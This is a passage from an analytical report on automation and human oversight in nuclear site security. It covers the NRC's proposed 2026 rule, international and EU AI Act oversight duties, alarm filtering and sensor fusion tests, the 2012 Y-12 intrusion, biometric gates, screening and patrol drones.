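It is hard to say how demanding the technical basis would be. The commission says it has drafted guidance on acceptable ways to meet the alternatives. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists 13 of the 15 drafts that accompany the proposal. Their titles cover subjects such as cybersecurity, fatigue and insider mitigation, but none refers to security leadership or alarm assessment. Outsiders couldn't study the technical bases that plants write, because plants would have to protect them and their security plans from disclosure. NRC inspectors could see both, but at an existing plant they would normally do so after the change.

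### Fewer responders, or none on site

The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders. Each plant would work out the number it needs and write it in its security plan. A plant could rely partly on police or other offsite responders, or entirely on them if the commission approved beforehand.

A plant that relied on outside responders would have to delay attackers long enough for them to arrive, layer its defences so that no single failure left the attackers unopposed, and plan for times when the police couldn't come. The NRC's training and qualification requirements for armed responders would not apply to police officers, but the plant would have to include the officers in its performance evaluations.

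The inequality from the fuel plant, A + R < D, shows what this would involve. With guards five minutes away, that plant had three minutes to assess an alarm. If the responders came from a police station 20 minutes away, the barriers would have to hold for more than 23 minutes to leave the same three. An owner who built barriers that held for 21 minutes would have one minute for assessment.

Offsite response could increase the pressure to automate assessment, even though the proposal keeps people in the alarm stations. An operator with one minute and several alarms is likely to accept whatever the filter outputs. When the NRC reviews a plan for offsite response, it should probably ask how much assessment time the plan assumes and whether that is enough for a person to assess the alarms.

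### Reactors that might need no guards

Another part of the proposal could remove people from security altogether. A target set is the group of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a radioactive release. Under the proposal, a target set is achievable if attackers within the design basis threat could defeat it, nobody could limit the damage in time, and the release would irreversibly exceed specified dose values.

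A plant with no achievable target sets would be exempt from the rest of 73.55, as long as its analysis didn't rely on active measures such as detection, operator action or armed response. That section would not require it to have alarm stations, a leader or responders, but it would still have to follow other rules on cybersecurity, access and information protection. A plant that did rely on active measures could limit its security programme to making sure those measures worked.

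This approach takes result-based regulation as far as it can go. Staffing two alarm stations would be a waste at a small reactor that couldn't release much radiation whatever attackers did to it. But the approach relies on a correct analysis, and the company that carries out the analysis saves a great deal of money if it finds no achievable target sets. If that finding is wrong, the reactor would also lack the people who might have noticed an attack.

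Section 73.100, written for advanced reactors, gives newer plants another security option. It came with Part 53, the licensing framework that the NRC published in March 2026. Designers of new reactors can build protection in from the start, whereas the existing fleet was designed without security in mind. Only Part 53 licensees may now choose between 73.55 and 73.100. The proposal would extend that choice to plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52 after the new rule takes effect, but plants that already hold operating licences would stay under 73.55. Under either section, a plant would start by identifying its achievable target sets.

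The commission seems unsure how 73.55 and 73.100 fit together. It asks commenters whether the new performance objective in 73.55 would benefit future licensees, given that 73.100 is already flexible. It also asks whether new plants should get relaxations that it based on the operating record of old ones. That question applies to automation too, because an AI filter at a new reactor would start with no history of local alarms, and the plant would have no record of operators catching the filter's mistakes.

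### The argument over the proposal

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the existing security regulations reflect "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). The commission's main arguments are that sensors have improved, that a fixed rule suits some sites badly, and that compliance costs more than necessary. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and nearly all of the savings would go to industry.

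The estimate of $45 million to $52 million a year covers the whole package, which also includes drug testing, fatigue rules and spent fuel storage. That is about half a million dollars for each of the roughly 95 operating US reactors. If a security officer costs a plant $120,000 a year, half a million pays for one round-the-clock post. Either the commission doesn't expect existing plants to cut their guard forces deeply, or it left voluntary cuts out of the estimate.

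The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) predicts the opposite. Edwin Lyman, the advocacy group's director of nuclear power safety, said "the clear objective of this rule" is to save reactor owners money. He also linked the rule to the NRC's recent elimination of its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which was formed after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

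One of Lyman's objections is that local police could be delayed by other priorities and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. Lyman's statement doesn't mention that a plant would need prior approval to rely entirely on police. That requirement weakens the charge that owners could simply dismiss their guards. The objection about police is still reasonable, because plants would need agreements with them on response times only "to the extent practicable".

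Another objection is that security forces would no longer have to prevent every attack that could cause severe damage and a larger release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A plant must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent a release that would expose a person at the site boundary to more than the dose set in other NRC rules, which is 25 rem, or five times a US nuclear worker's annual limit. The commission replies that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true of plants that change nothing, but a plant could adopt the looser objective.

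Neither objection is about automation, and the statement doesn't discuss the clause on the onsite leader. That clause would most directly let technology replace a named person, but it has attracted less attention than saliva tests. The NRC held a public meeting on the proposal in July. Nuclear News' account of the meeting, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), lists eight changes to drug testing, training and working hours but describes the physical security changes only in general terms.

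The NRC's case is strongest where a plant can measure the result easily and often, such as how well cameras perform in low light. It is weakest for the leader, because the leader's judgement matters mainly during an attack and a plant can test it only in exercises. The same proposal would make some of these exercises less frequent.

### What would apply to the fuel plant

The imagined fuel plant isn't a reactor, so section 73.55 doesn't apply to it. If it held enough high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel that many new reactor designs need, section 73.67 would apply, which covers material of moderate strategic significance. The proposal would strengthen that section because the NRC now considers such uranium more dangerous than it used to. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes this change.

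The proposed 73.67(d) would require the plant to detect and assess intrusions promptly, and to delay a theft long enough for responders to impede it. The plant could monitor the area with "an intrusion alarm or other device or procedures". The section would not require a staffed alarm station or a minimum number of guards. A person would have to approve the security procedures in writing, and the commission would have to approve any alternative measure in advance.

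The plant would therefore be freer to automate under the stricter rule than a reactor is. Under 73.67(d), the manager could let the filter close alarms by itself if the plant could show that assessment was still prompt and reliable. An operator has to check both how demanding a security rule is and how many people it names, because a more demanding rule doesn't necessarily name more people.

### International, British and Canadian rules

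The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, specify results for some functions and call for people in others. States should base protection on their own assessment of the threat, which lets them choose different means. For the most sensitive material, the recommendations also call for a permanently staffed central alarm station and a 24-hour guarding service. They give the two-person rule as one example of how to keep the innermost areas under constant surveillance, so cameras might in principle do the same job.

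The recommendations are voluntary, so a country that allowed an unstaffed alarm station at such a facility would be going against them but not breaking a treaty.

British regulation puts more weight on results. ONR's Security Assessment Principles, first published in 2017, set out the security outcomes that a site must achieve, and the operator explains how it will achieve them in a security plan that ONR must approve. A regulator can therefore let the operator choose the methods and still review them before use. The NRC's shortcut for the onsite leader would not include that review. British operators do not choose every measure, though, because the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialised police force, provides armed protection at the sites that need it.

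Canada has relied more on requiring people in specific roles. Its Nuclear Security Regulations, which date from 2000, have long required high-security sites such as power reactors to keep an officer in the security monitoring room at all times and an armed response force on site. In 2021 the CNSC consulted on making the regulations less prescriptive. All three regulators that drew up the chart of AI systems have therefore been moving towards rules that specify results. This makes the chart more important than its disclaimer suggests, because where the rules don't require a person in a specific role, inspectors will need another way to judge an automated system.

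### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act also requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

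The EU AI Act requires a person to oversee the system but doesn't prescribe one form of oversight. The measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. An alarm filter could comply if an operator approves every alarm closure, or if an operator supervises the filter and can switch it off. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

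The Act has limited reach at nuclear sites because most of these duties apply only to uses on a list of high-risk systems. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and the Act's introductory text describes such components as protecting the physical integrity of critical infrastructure. On that reading, an alarm filter at a power reactor might qualify, but the same filter at a fuel plant might not, because a fuel plant doesn't supply electricity. The category excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity. It also excludes gates that only check whether people are who they claim to be, even when the gate controls access to uranium at the fuel plant.

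The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. Governments could argue that protecting nuclear material falls under this exemption, and it isn't obvious how a court would treat a private company guarding a commercial reactor.

The Act as adopted would have applied the duty to listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an operator needs to check the amended text before relying on either date. National licensing conditions apply in the meantime, and they will probably determine more of the requirements for most nuclear security systems in Europe than the Act does.

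## Detecting intruders and assessing alarms

When a disturbance at a fuel plant's fence exceeds the sensor's threshold, equipment automatically sends a signal to the alarm station by cable or radio, shows the operator where the alarm came from, and brings up a camera image. A person then assesses the cause and, if necessary, dispatches guards.

### Why a person assesses the alarm

US guidance for power reactors accepts two ways of assessing a perimeter alarm, according to Horowitz (2026) in *Topical Report for DMA*. Both require someone to look. In the first, fixed cameras show the alarm stations a recording of whatever set off the sensor and of the moments before it. In the second, guards at fixed posts each watch one direction and report to both alarm stations.

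Operators also have to work out what caused an alarm. In a flowchart in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016), the operator first checks whether the alarm comes from a real or attempted intrusion. If it doesn't, the operator checks whether authorised work, such as a sensor test, set it off, and then whether it is a nuisance alarm. An alarm whose cause nobody can find is a false alarm. Separating nuisance alarms from false alarms helps with repairs, because frequent nuisance alarms can mean that the sensor doesn't suit its surroundings, while frequent false alarms can point to a faulty part.

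Answering the flowchart's first question takes a lot of information. For *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, Speed (2019) interviewed two former alarm station operators at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops and tests security equipment. To judge an alarm, they wanted to know whether work was scheduled in the area, how weather affects that type of sensor, which other sensors had tripped and in what order, and what activity is normal at that location. One operator rated 78 of 85 pieces of information as critical or nearly so.

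The list comes from only two people, but it helps explain why people still assess alarms. Image software has only the picture, while the operator may also know that a roofer is working late. Work schedules and weather readings are already data, so a plant could give the software some of this knowledge by connecting the systems. Speed also points out that the intruder who matters most is trying to hide from the operator. More data won't necessarily solve that problem.

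The two main US agencies mean different things by "detection". For the NRC, a sensor that raises an alarm has detected the intruder. The Department of Energy (DOE) calls that sensing and, like the IAEA's handbook, counts detection only after assessment. Training slides in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), from the DOE agency that runs the US nuclear weapons sites, give the formula:

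P(detection) = P(sensor alarm) × P(correct assessment)

If the sensors raise an alarm for 95% of intrusions and operators assess 90% of those alarms correctly, the site detects 85.5% of intrusions. A supplier who quotes 95% may be giving only the sensors' alarm rate.

### Video analytics and sensor fusion

Video analytics is software that looks for people or vehicles in camera images. In *Field Evaluation of New Exterior Video Motion Detection Systems*, Malone (1989) tested early products from four manufacturers at Sandia. Depending on the product, hand-written rules ignored objects that were too small, objects moving at the wrong speed, or changes across the whole scene, such as a passing cloud. Malone first looked for settings that caught every test crossing in the hardest conditions, and only then counted nuisance alarms, because a more sensitive system tends to raise more of them. Modern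 classifiers are better at telling a deer from a person, but their users still have to balance catching intruders against limiting nuisance alarms.

Sensor fusion combines the signals from several sensors. Suppose a radar and a camera each detect 95% of intruders, and their misses are independent. A system that raises an alarm when either sensor detects something will catch 99.75% of intruders, but it will also pass on the nuisance alarms from both. A system that raises an alarm only when both detect something will catch only about 90% of intruders, but it will have far fewer nuisance alarms, since wind in the grass seldom produces the same false target on both.

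Sandia and a small company, Management Sciences Inc., have developed an algorithm called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) that switches between the two rules as conditions change. According to *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025), the algorithm joins sensor reports of each object's position, direction and speed into tracks, and raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate motion towards the site. A camera then turns to the spot and sends a picture to the officer. Russell includes a radar screen from a brief rain shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm that an operator could not realistically have picked out.

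### Ranking, suppressing and dispatching

A plant can use such software to rank alarms, to suppress them or to dispatch responders.

Software that ranks alarms puts the most likely intrusions at the top of the operator's list and leaves every alarm on it. The operator can disagree with the order, and on a quiet night a bad ranking wastes only a little time. In the fuel plant's storm, though, the operator gets to only six of the twenty alarms, so the one ranked fifteenth goes unchecked, just as it would if the software had suppressed it.

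When software suppresses alarms, as DMA does, the operator sees only the ones it lets through. Each suppressed signal gets an automatic no to the first question in the DOE flowchart, so nobody responds. Even an operator who watches the screen constantly can't overrule a decision that never appears there. Suppression is therefore an automated decision, which puts it in region four of the regulators' chart. People can at most audit the suppressed alarms afterwards, and only if the plant keeps them.

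Sensors have always suppressed signals. A fence sensor, for example, ignores anything below its threshold, and a technician can say what that threshold will ignore and check it with a known load. Fusion algorithms and trained classifiers differ from such sensors partly in degree, but it is much harder to describe everything they will ignore.

The US reactor rule is hard to apply to signals that never become alarms. Horowitz says a reactor using DMA for both detection and assessment might need exemptions or approved alternatives. The specific requirements Horowitz lists cover fences, the clear strip beside them, vehicle barriers, entry points and escorts, but not who assesses the signals that the algorithm discards. A plant could meet all of these requirements and still let software dismiss thousands of signals a day without human review.

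If the software dispatches responders, guards set off as soon as the alarm sounds and the operator assesses it while they travel. The time needed falls from the sum of the assessment and response times to the longer of the two. At the fuel plant, three minutes of assessment and five of travel would take five minutes instead of eight. The operator could still recall the guards, and so would be supervising the dispatch instead of approving it.

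The disadvantage is that guards would also go out for every nuisance alarm, such as one caused by a fox, and would then be unavailable elsewhere. The operators Speed interviewed also considered the safest route, hazards on the way and each officer's position before sending anyone. Software could use the same information to suggest a dispatch, which the operator would confirm with one button. That would save most of the time and still require a person's approval.

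### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a large site has 200 sensors, each producing one nuisance alarm a day. This would be a well-run site, since the target in NRC guidance is similar, at no more than one per zone per day. Its operators would still get about 67 nuisance alarms in an eight-hour shift. A filter that removed 95% of them would leave about three.

The filter will also remove some real alarms. If the sensors catch 95% of intrusions and the filter passes 98% of those, the share that reaches the operator is:

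0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

Detection, as the NRC defines it, falls from 95% to 93.1%. Out of 1,000 intrusions, the filter would hide 19 that the sensors had picked up.

The lighter workload repays this loss only if it makes operators enough better at recognising the real alarms that remain. Call the share they assess correctly without the filter a₀, and the share with it a₁. The filter helps when:

a₁ > a₀ ÷ 0.98

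Operators who recognise 90% of real alarms without the filter would have to recognise about 92% with it to keep the site's overall detection the same, which seems achievable. Operators who already recognise more than 98% can't improve enough to make up for the real alarms the filter removes, so the filter would lower overall detection.

On an ordinary night the filter probably isn't worth using. At 30 seconds each, checking 67 alarms takes about 34 minutes of an eight-hour shift. But alarms tend to come in bursts. If one of twenty alarms during a storm is real, an operator who checks six at random has a 30% chance of checking the real one. With the filter, about one nuisance alarm would remain, and that chance would be 98%.

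A plant could therefore use a filter to rank alarms in normal conditions and suppress them only when there are more than the operator can check. The plant would need to test the filter in storms before relying on it, because the filter may well make the most mistakes in rain and wind.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had participants judge simulated computer-network alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms was slower and less precise, but did not catch a significantly different share of real attacks. This suggests that filtering out false alarms would save operators time without making them much better at recognising intruders.

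Network alarms are only a rough guide to fence alarms, because real intrusions are far rarer at fences. If the 200-sensor site had one intrusion in ten years, its operators would handle 730,000 nuisance alarms in that time without the filter and 36,500 with it. Real alarms would be extremely rare either way, and people are more likely to miss rare targets, as Speed, Wheeler and colleagues note in *Characterizing Human Performance*.

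The plant can also make up the loss by making its sensors more sensitive, without any improvement by the operator. Russell gives the ability to do this as one of DMA's advantages, since the filter removes most of the extra nuisance alarms. If the more sensitive sensors caught 98% of intrusions instead of 95%, alarms for about 96% of intrusions would pass the filter, more than the site caught before. The plant would need to confirm that the filter still passed 98% of real alarms at the new setting.

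It can do that fairly easily if it keeps the raw sensor signals. Engineers can then see whether the sensor or the filter caused a missed test crossing. To show with 95% confidence that the filter passes at least 98% of real alarms, they would need it to pass 149 test alarms in a row, counting only crossings that the sensors detected.

### Tests at nuclear sites

Sandia has tested DMA since 2015 at its own sites and at working reactors. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports the main results, and *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) reports those from the desert test.

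| Test | Period for counting nuisance alarms | Before fusion | After fusion | Detection of test intruders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional double fence, 2015 | July to December | Over 150,000 | 1 | Exceeded DOE requirements |
| Desert, outside the fence, reported in 2021 | 28 hours | 158,599 | 0 | 35 out of 35 for each of four ways of moving |
| D.C. Cook reactor site, Lake Michigan, 2022 | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife | Exceeded DOE requirements for all but one type of intruder |
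| Waterford reactor site, Louisiana, 2022 | 15 days | Thousands | Less than one a day, from birds | Exceeded DOE requirements where the radar had a clear view |

The 2015 result is impressive because six months is long enough to include many kinds of weather. The desert result is much weaker than it looks, because if nuisance alarms arrive at random, a system that averages 2.6 a day still has about a 5% chance of producing none in 28 hours. A rate of 2.6 a day is well above the NRC's target for a zone. Russell said at the time that it was premature to state a nuisance alarm rate. Five years later, *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) still gave a 28-hour period for the results outside the fence.

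The large "before" figures also make the percentage of alarms removed a poor measure of what fusion achieves, and the number left per day is more informative. The desert sensors produced about 94 nuisance alarms a minute, more than any site would show an operator, and Russell suspected that a bad camera or an unstable tower had caused many of them. One expert consulted by Baweja and colleagues had tested commercial video analytics against simulated intrusions and found that comparing products' true and false alarms takes a careful method.

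Detecting all 35 intruders in 35 attempts supports a detection rate of at least 92% with 95% confidence. It doesn't prove that the system catches everyone, because a system that caught 92% of intruders would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 35 tests. The usual NRC target is 90% at the same confidence, which takes 30 successes out of 30. These tests measure whether the system raises an alarm, not how well an operator would then assess it.

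Sandia also tested DMA 576 times at a mock-up of a small reactor site and again reported that it exceeded DOE requirements. Russell estimates that a perimeter designed around DMA would cost 40% less than a traditional one, partly because it would need less fencing, no lights for detection and no trenches for cables. Some of that saving comes from removing other layers of protection. If a filter is added to an existing double fence, another layer may catch its mistakes, but that is less likely if the filter replaces part of the fence.

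The results for drones, from 95 flights, are more mixed. Combining each of three commercial radars with a radio detector raised the share of flights detected from 23% to 42%, from 54% to 67% and from 80% to 88%, so even the best combination missed about one flight in eight. Nuisance alarms fell in every case, in one from 509 a day to four. Combining sensors therefore increased detection while reducing nuisance alarms, which a filter on a single sensor can't do.

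Sandia helped to develop DMA and ran these tests. After discussing the results in 2024, the NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment, which Sandia expected to finish in June 2026. Under draft NRC guidance, the plant and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, should test new detection systems. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it can hardly count as independent when testing an algorithm it helped to develop.

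Horowitz also expects difficulty with the NRC's division of perimeters into segments. NRC guidance recommends segments of no more than 100 metres, short enough for one person to see all of a segment from one end, but DMA was designed to cover a full circle without segments. Ground, sun and wind vary around a site, so Horowitz thinks each segment would probably need its own tests. If that meant 30 crossings per segment, a perimeter with 20 segments would need 600 crossings, perhaps repeated after each major software change.

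### The Y-12 intrusion

The case for keeping a person in charge of assessing alarms depends on that person doing it well. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three activists cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building with spray paint and human blood, according to the record of a hearing in the US House of Representatives. Y-12 is part of the US weapons programme and follows different rules from civil sites, but like them it relied on sensors, cameras and an alarm station.

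The sensors worked. All the alarms reached the site's new alarm system, Argus, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 15*. The rest of the response went badly wrong, as the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes:

- Nobody promptly sent an officer to look, although staff knew at once that several alarms had gone off.
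- An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which site policy did not allow for this purpose. The activists were in the picture, cutting a fence, but the officer didn't notice them.
- Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.
- Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.
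- The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

Poor maintenance made these mistakes more likely. The fixed camera that should have covered the area had been out of order for about six months. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had given its cameras a lower priority. Managers relied on officers to check in person wherever equipment was broken, but didn't tell them at the start of a shift what was broken. Staff who tested the cameras checked only that each one produced a picture. Another feature of the equipment had failed too, and the inspectors thought it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

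Two months earlier, a DOE assessment that looked only at the alarm system had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. In the training formula, the first factor was high, but the second was close to zero that night.

Argus may have made assessment harder. Y-12 connected it to old sensors and wiring, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Over the next 27 months, these made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled, and operators called them a repeated distraction. Before the changeover, staff listed almost 200 problems with the new system, 36 of them critical, but the project manager put off dealing with them. The contractor running the site also suggested that the text-heavy display might have hurt the guards' performance.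 A separate DOE review, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023), blamed a combination of camera outages, high false alarm rates and the guards' improper response.

Video analytics might have helped that night by drawing a box around each person on the movable camera's screen, which would have given the officer another chance to notice them. Such software is a form of decision support that adds information without hiding any.

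A suppression filter would have been a much less certain improvement. It would have reduced the distracting alarms, but it couldn't have used pictures from a camera that had been broken for six months. If Y-12 had trained it on the guards' past decisions, it might also have learned to treat people beside the building at night as harmless. Replacing the old sensors, as the inspectors recommended, was a more reliable way to reduce nuisance alarms.

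If a plant installs an alarm filter, the filter should stop suppressing alarms in any zone where a sensor or camera it depends on has failed. Operators would then get every alarm from that zone until someone fixed the equipment, which would also give the plant a strong reason to fix it quickly.

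## Controlling entry, patrolling and using force

Unlike an alarm filter, which changes what an operator sees, a gate, patrol drone or gun acts directly on people, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a study from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes entry gates, checkpoint scanners and robot patrols as making real-time decisions, often with little human intervention. It also calls for continuous human oversight and the means to intervene immediately. Whether a plant can combine real-time automated decisions with that oversight depends mostly on how long it has to correct a mistake.

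### Biometric entry

When an employee enrols at a face-recognition gate, software turns a photograph into a list of numbers called a template. At each later entry, the gate makes a new template, compares it with the stored one and calculates a match score. The gate opens if the score reaches a threshold the plant has set.

A false rejection keeps out the right person, and a false acceptance lets in the wrong one. The same face scores differently in poor light or behind new glasses, and some strangers look alike, so no threshold eliminates both errors. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also refuses more staff. These invented rates show the trade-off at a site with 2,000 entries a day:

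| Threshold | False rejection rate | Staff refused per day | Chance that the gate admits an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Medium | 1% | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 5% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

A supplier can make either error rate look excellent by moving the threshold, so a buyer needs to see both rates at the same threshold.

The table assumes that each person also presents a badge, so the software only has to compare the face with one template. Without a badge, it has to search every template on file. With 1,000 people on file, and an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false match in each comparison, a stranger's chance of matching somebody is:

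1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed reactor rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let US plants use another "personnel identification system" in place of numbered badges. A plant that relied on facial recognition alone would need a much higher match threshold, and so would refuse entry to more of its own staff.

### The 20 people refused

At the medium threshold, the gate refuses 20 employees a day, and someone has to check them. The proposed rule would still require plants to make an individual responsible for the last access control point before the protected area, so an officer there would probably do the checks. At three minutes each, they would take an hour a day in total. If half the day's entries come in the half hour before the day shift, ten of the refusals will come then too, and checking them will occupy one officer for the whole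 half hour. A plant that bought the gate to eliminate an officer's post would still need the officer at the busiest time.

That officer also largely determines how secure the gate is. Let f be the chance that the gate accepts an impostor, and e the chance that the officer waves through an impostor whom the gate has refused. Then:

P(impostor gets in) = f + (1 − f)e

If f is 0.1% and e is 5%, an impostor gets in about 5.1% of the time. The high threshold would cut f to 0.01%, but the impostor's overall success rate would only fall to about 5.0%, and the officer would have 100 people to check each day instead of 20. The extra work might well raise e.

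The officer would also learn to assume that refusals are false alarms, because over ten years the gate would wrongly refuse about 73,000 entries and might not stop a single impostor. The plant would gain more from improving the officer's check than from buying a better algorithm. For example, it could move refused staff to a desk away from the queue and have a supervisor who knows them confirm their identity.

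The refusals may not be spread evenly either. Baweja and colleagues warn that access systems can perform differently across demographic groups. Suppose the gate wrongly refuses 0.5% of 1,800 entries and 5.5% of the other 200. The average is still 1%, but a tenth of the entries produce 11 of the 20 refusals. The same employees would have to prove their identity repeatedly, and officers might start letting them through on sight. Baweja and colleagues recommend testing the system regularly and suspending it if it shows disparities. A plant could suspend it only if it had another way to check everyone.

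### Screening bags and vehicles

An X-ray scanner at a checkpoint makes an image of each bag. An image classifier then scores parts of the image by how closely they resemble objects it was trained to find, such as guns. If a score passes the threshold, the software refers the bag to an officer, who studies the image, opens the bag and questions the owner if necessary. The US Transportation Security Administration is exploring AI for screening luggage, and Baweja and colleagues suggest that nuclear checkpoints could use similar technology.

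The share of prohibited items that get through depends on what happens to the bags the software doesn't flag. The officer could still look at every image, with the software drawing a box around anything suspicious, or the unflagged bags could go straight through. Suppose an officer working alone misses 20% of prohibited items and the software misses 10%. If the officer sees every image, and the two make their mistakes independently, only 2% of prohibited items get past both. If the officer sees only flagged bags, at least 10% get through. An officer who sees every image but gets used to looking only inside the boxes will miss close to as many as one who sees only flagged bags, even though the written procedure hasn't changed.

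Developers also need a list of items for the classifier to detect. The proposed US rule covers firearms, explosives, incendiary devices and "other items which could be used to commit radiological sabotage". Developers can collect training images for the first three, but the last category is open-ended. A wrench, for example, may be a tool or a means of sabotage depending on who has it and where they are going. An officer who knows the day's maintenance schedule has some chance of telling the difference. But officers can't identify everything either, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would drop disease-causing agents from its definition of contraband because plants can't reasonably identify them.

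The proposed rule would require vehicle searches, whether done by people or technology, to cover at least the cab, engine compartment, undercarriage and cargo area. Software could compare a picture of the undercarriage with a reference picture of the same model and flag any differences, but an officer would have to find out what they were. The rule would also require plants to monitor vehicle searches so that they could start a response if necessary. Plants could exempt bulk loads from the search for safety or operational reasons, but an armed member of the security organisation would have to escort each exempted load until it reached its destination or staff had unloaded and verified it.

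### Overseeing decisions made in seconds

The Pacific Northwest study's requirements are hard to reconcile. Baweja and colleagues say that plants should use AI only as decision support, but a gate that opens automatically goes beyond that. They also use "continuous" oversight loosely. In one passage it means checking outputs "at regular defined intervals" and running unannounced tests, which is audit, but their checklist calls for immediate intervention, which is supervision.

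A system can act without approval and still be under real supervision, as long as a person has time to notice a mistake and undo it before it does lasting harm. If N is the time to notice, U the time to undo and H the time until the harm is lasting, then:

N + U < H

An ordinary gate fails this test because an impostor can walk through in perhaps three seconds, and guards then have to search the plant. A lobby with two doors allows more time. If the inner door stays shut for 15 seconds, an officer who needs five seconds to notice the wrong face and two to lock the door has eight seconds to spare.

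Those 15 seconds require a lot of space and staff at the main entrance. If 1,000 people arrive in half an hour and each occupies a lobby for 15 seconds, the site needs nine lobbies, and several officers because someone new arrives every 1.8 seconds. A vault that 20 people enter in a day needs only one lobby, so the plant can supervise its door properly. It would be more accurate to call the oversight at the main gate an audit, and the plant should rely on barriers further in to stop anyone wrongly admitted there.

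### Patrol robots and drones

Most published examples of robots at nuclear sites involve inspection, not guarding. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes deployments ranging from manually operated drones for particular inspections to robot dogs that survey radiation automatically. At Sellafield in England, a robot dog had been inspecting hazardous areas for two years when a team first operated it from outside the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield*. Operating the robot from off site did not make it more autonomous.

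The Y-12 National Security Complex, the US weapons site that activists broke into in 2012, has come closer to using robots for security. Y-12's *Robots help reduce risk in emergency response* reports that staff sent one of the site's two robot dogs to a possible chemical spill on 19 June 2025. Responders 30 yards away used its cameras to look under pallets and behind barrels while a drone provided a view from above. Staff have also demonstrated a robot retrieving a suspicious package. The site is still investigating the robots' use in security incidents, and people guide them through tasks such as picking things up.

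The most autonomous of the nuclear examples is a British trial at Winfrith, a former reactor test site in Dorset. Four suppliers were to test ground vehicles and drones there throughout 2025, according to *Innovative new security systems trialled at former nuclear site* by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites. The Defence and Security Accelerator, the government body that ran the competition, published the specification in *Remote Monitoring of Sensitive Sites Phase 2*. The system should detect an intrusion, work out what to do, and track the intruder until the control room tells it to stop. It should need "minimal (ideally zero)" human involvement.

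When bidders asked whether the system itself had to decide what action to take, the Defence and Security Accelerator replied that the requirement was to send real-time information to the control room, and that anything beyond that would add value. It also ruled out fully autonomous systems that give the operator no control. Operators must be able to override the system at any time and run it manually from the control room.

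A system can meet both demands on paper, since one is about how often people act and the other is about whether they can, but this is harder in a real control room. The specification's ideal is at least six vehicles that can deploy at once, and one person probably couldn't steer six drones by hand in fog. A single command to stop them all would be more useful. Even stopping a drone takes some planning. The accelerator warns bidders that a drone's failsafe takes the most direct flight path, which may cross a no-fly zone.

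The vehicles may carry loudspeakers, smoke, strobe lights and noise devices to deter or delay an intruder, and paint or powder to mark one. These effects are mostly temporary, but smoke could also block the cameras' view, and a startled worker could fall. A collision could cause permanent harm, so the specification requires vehicles to avoid people and to immobilise themselves safely if the system fails.

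The trial requires the system not to assume that a detection is false until it has confirmed this on the spot, which avoids a weakness of alarm filters. Sending a drone to look at a fox uses some battery but leaves the guards where they are. At a site with 200 nuisance alarms a day, ten-minute flights would total about 33 hours, or five to six hours for each of six drones. That seems possible with enough spare batteries, though perhaps not in a storm, when many alarms come at once and the drones may be unable to fly.

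Winfrith was a sensible place to start, because the authority had already removed most of the hazardous material. The Defence and Security Accelerator also required the site's existing security to keep running, so a mistake by a trial system wouldn't leave a gap. A good result there would still be weak evidence of how the systems would perform at a site holding large amounts of plutonium. Outsiders may not learn much about the results, since the final demonstration was to be a closed event and the site's security team has to approve anything published about the trial.

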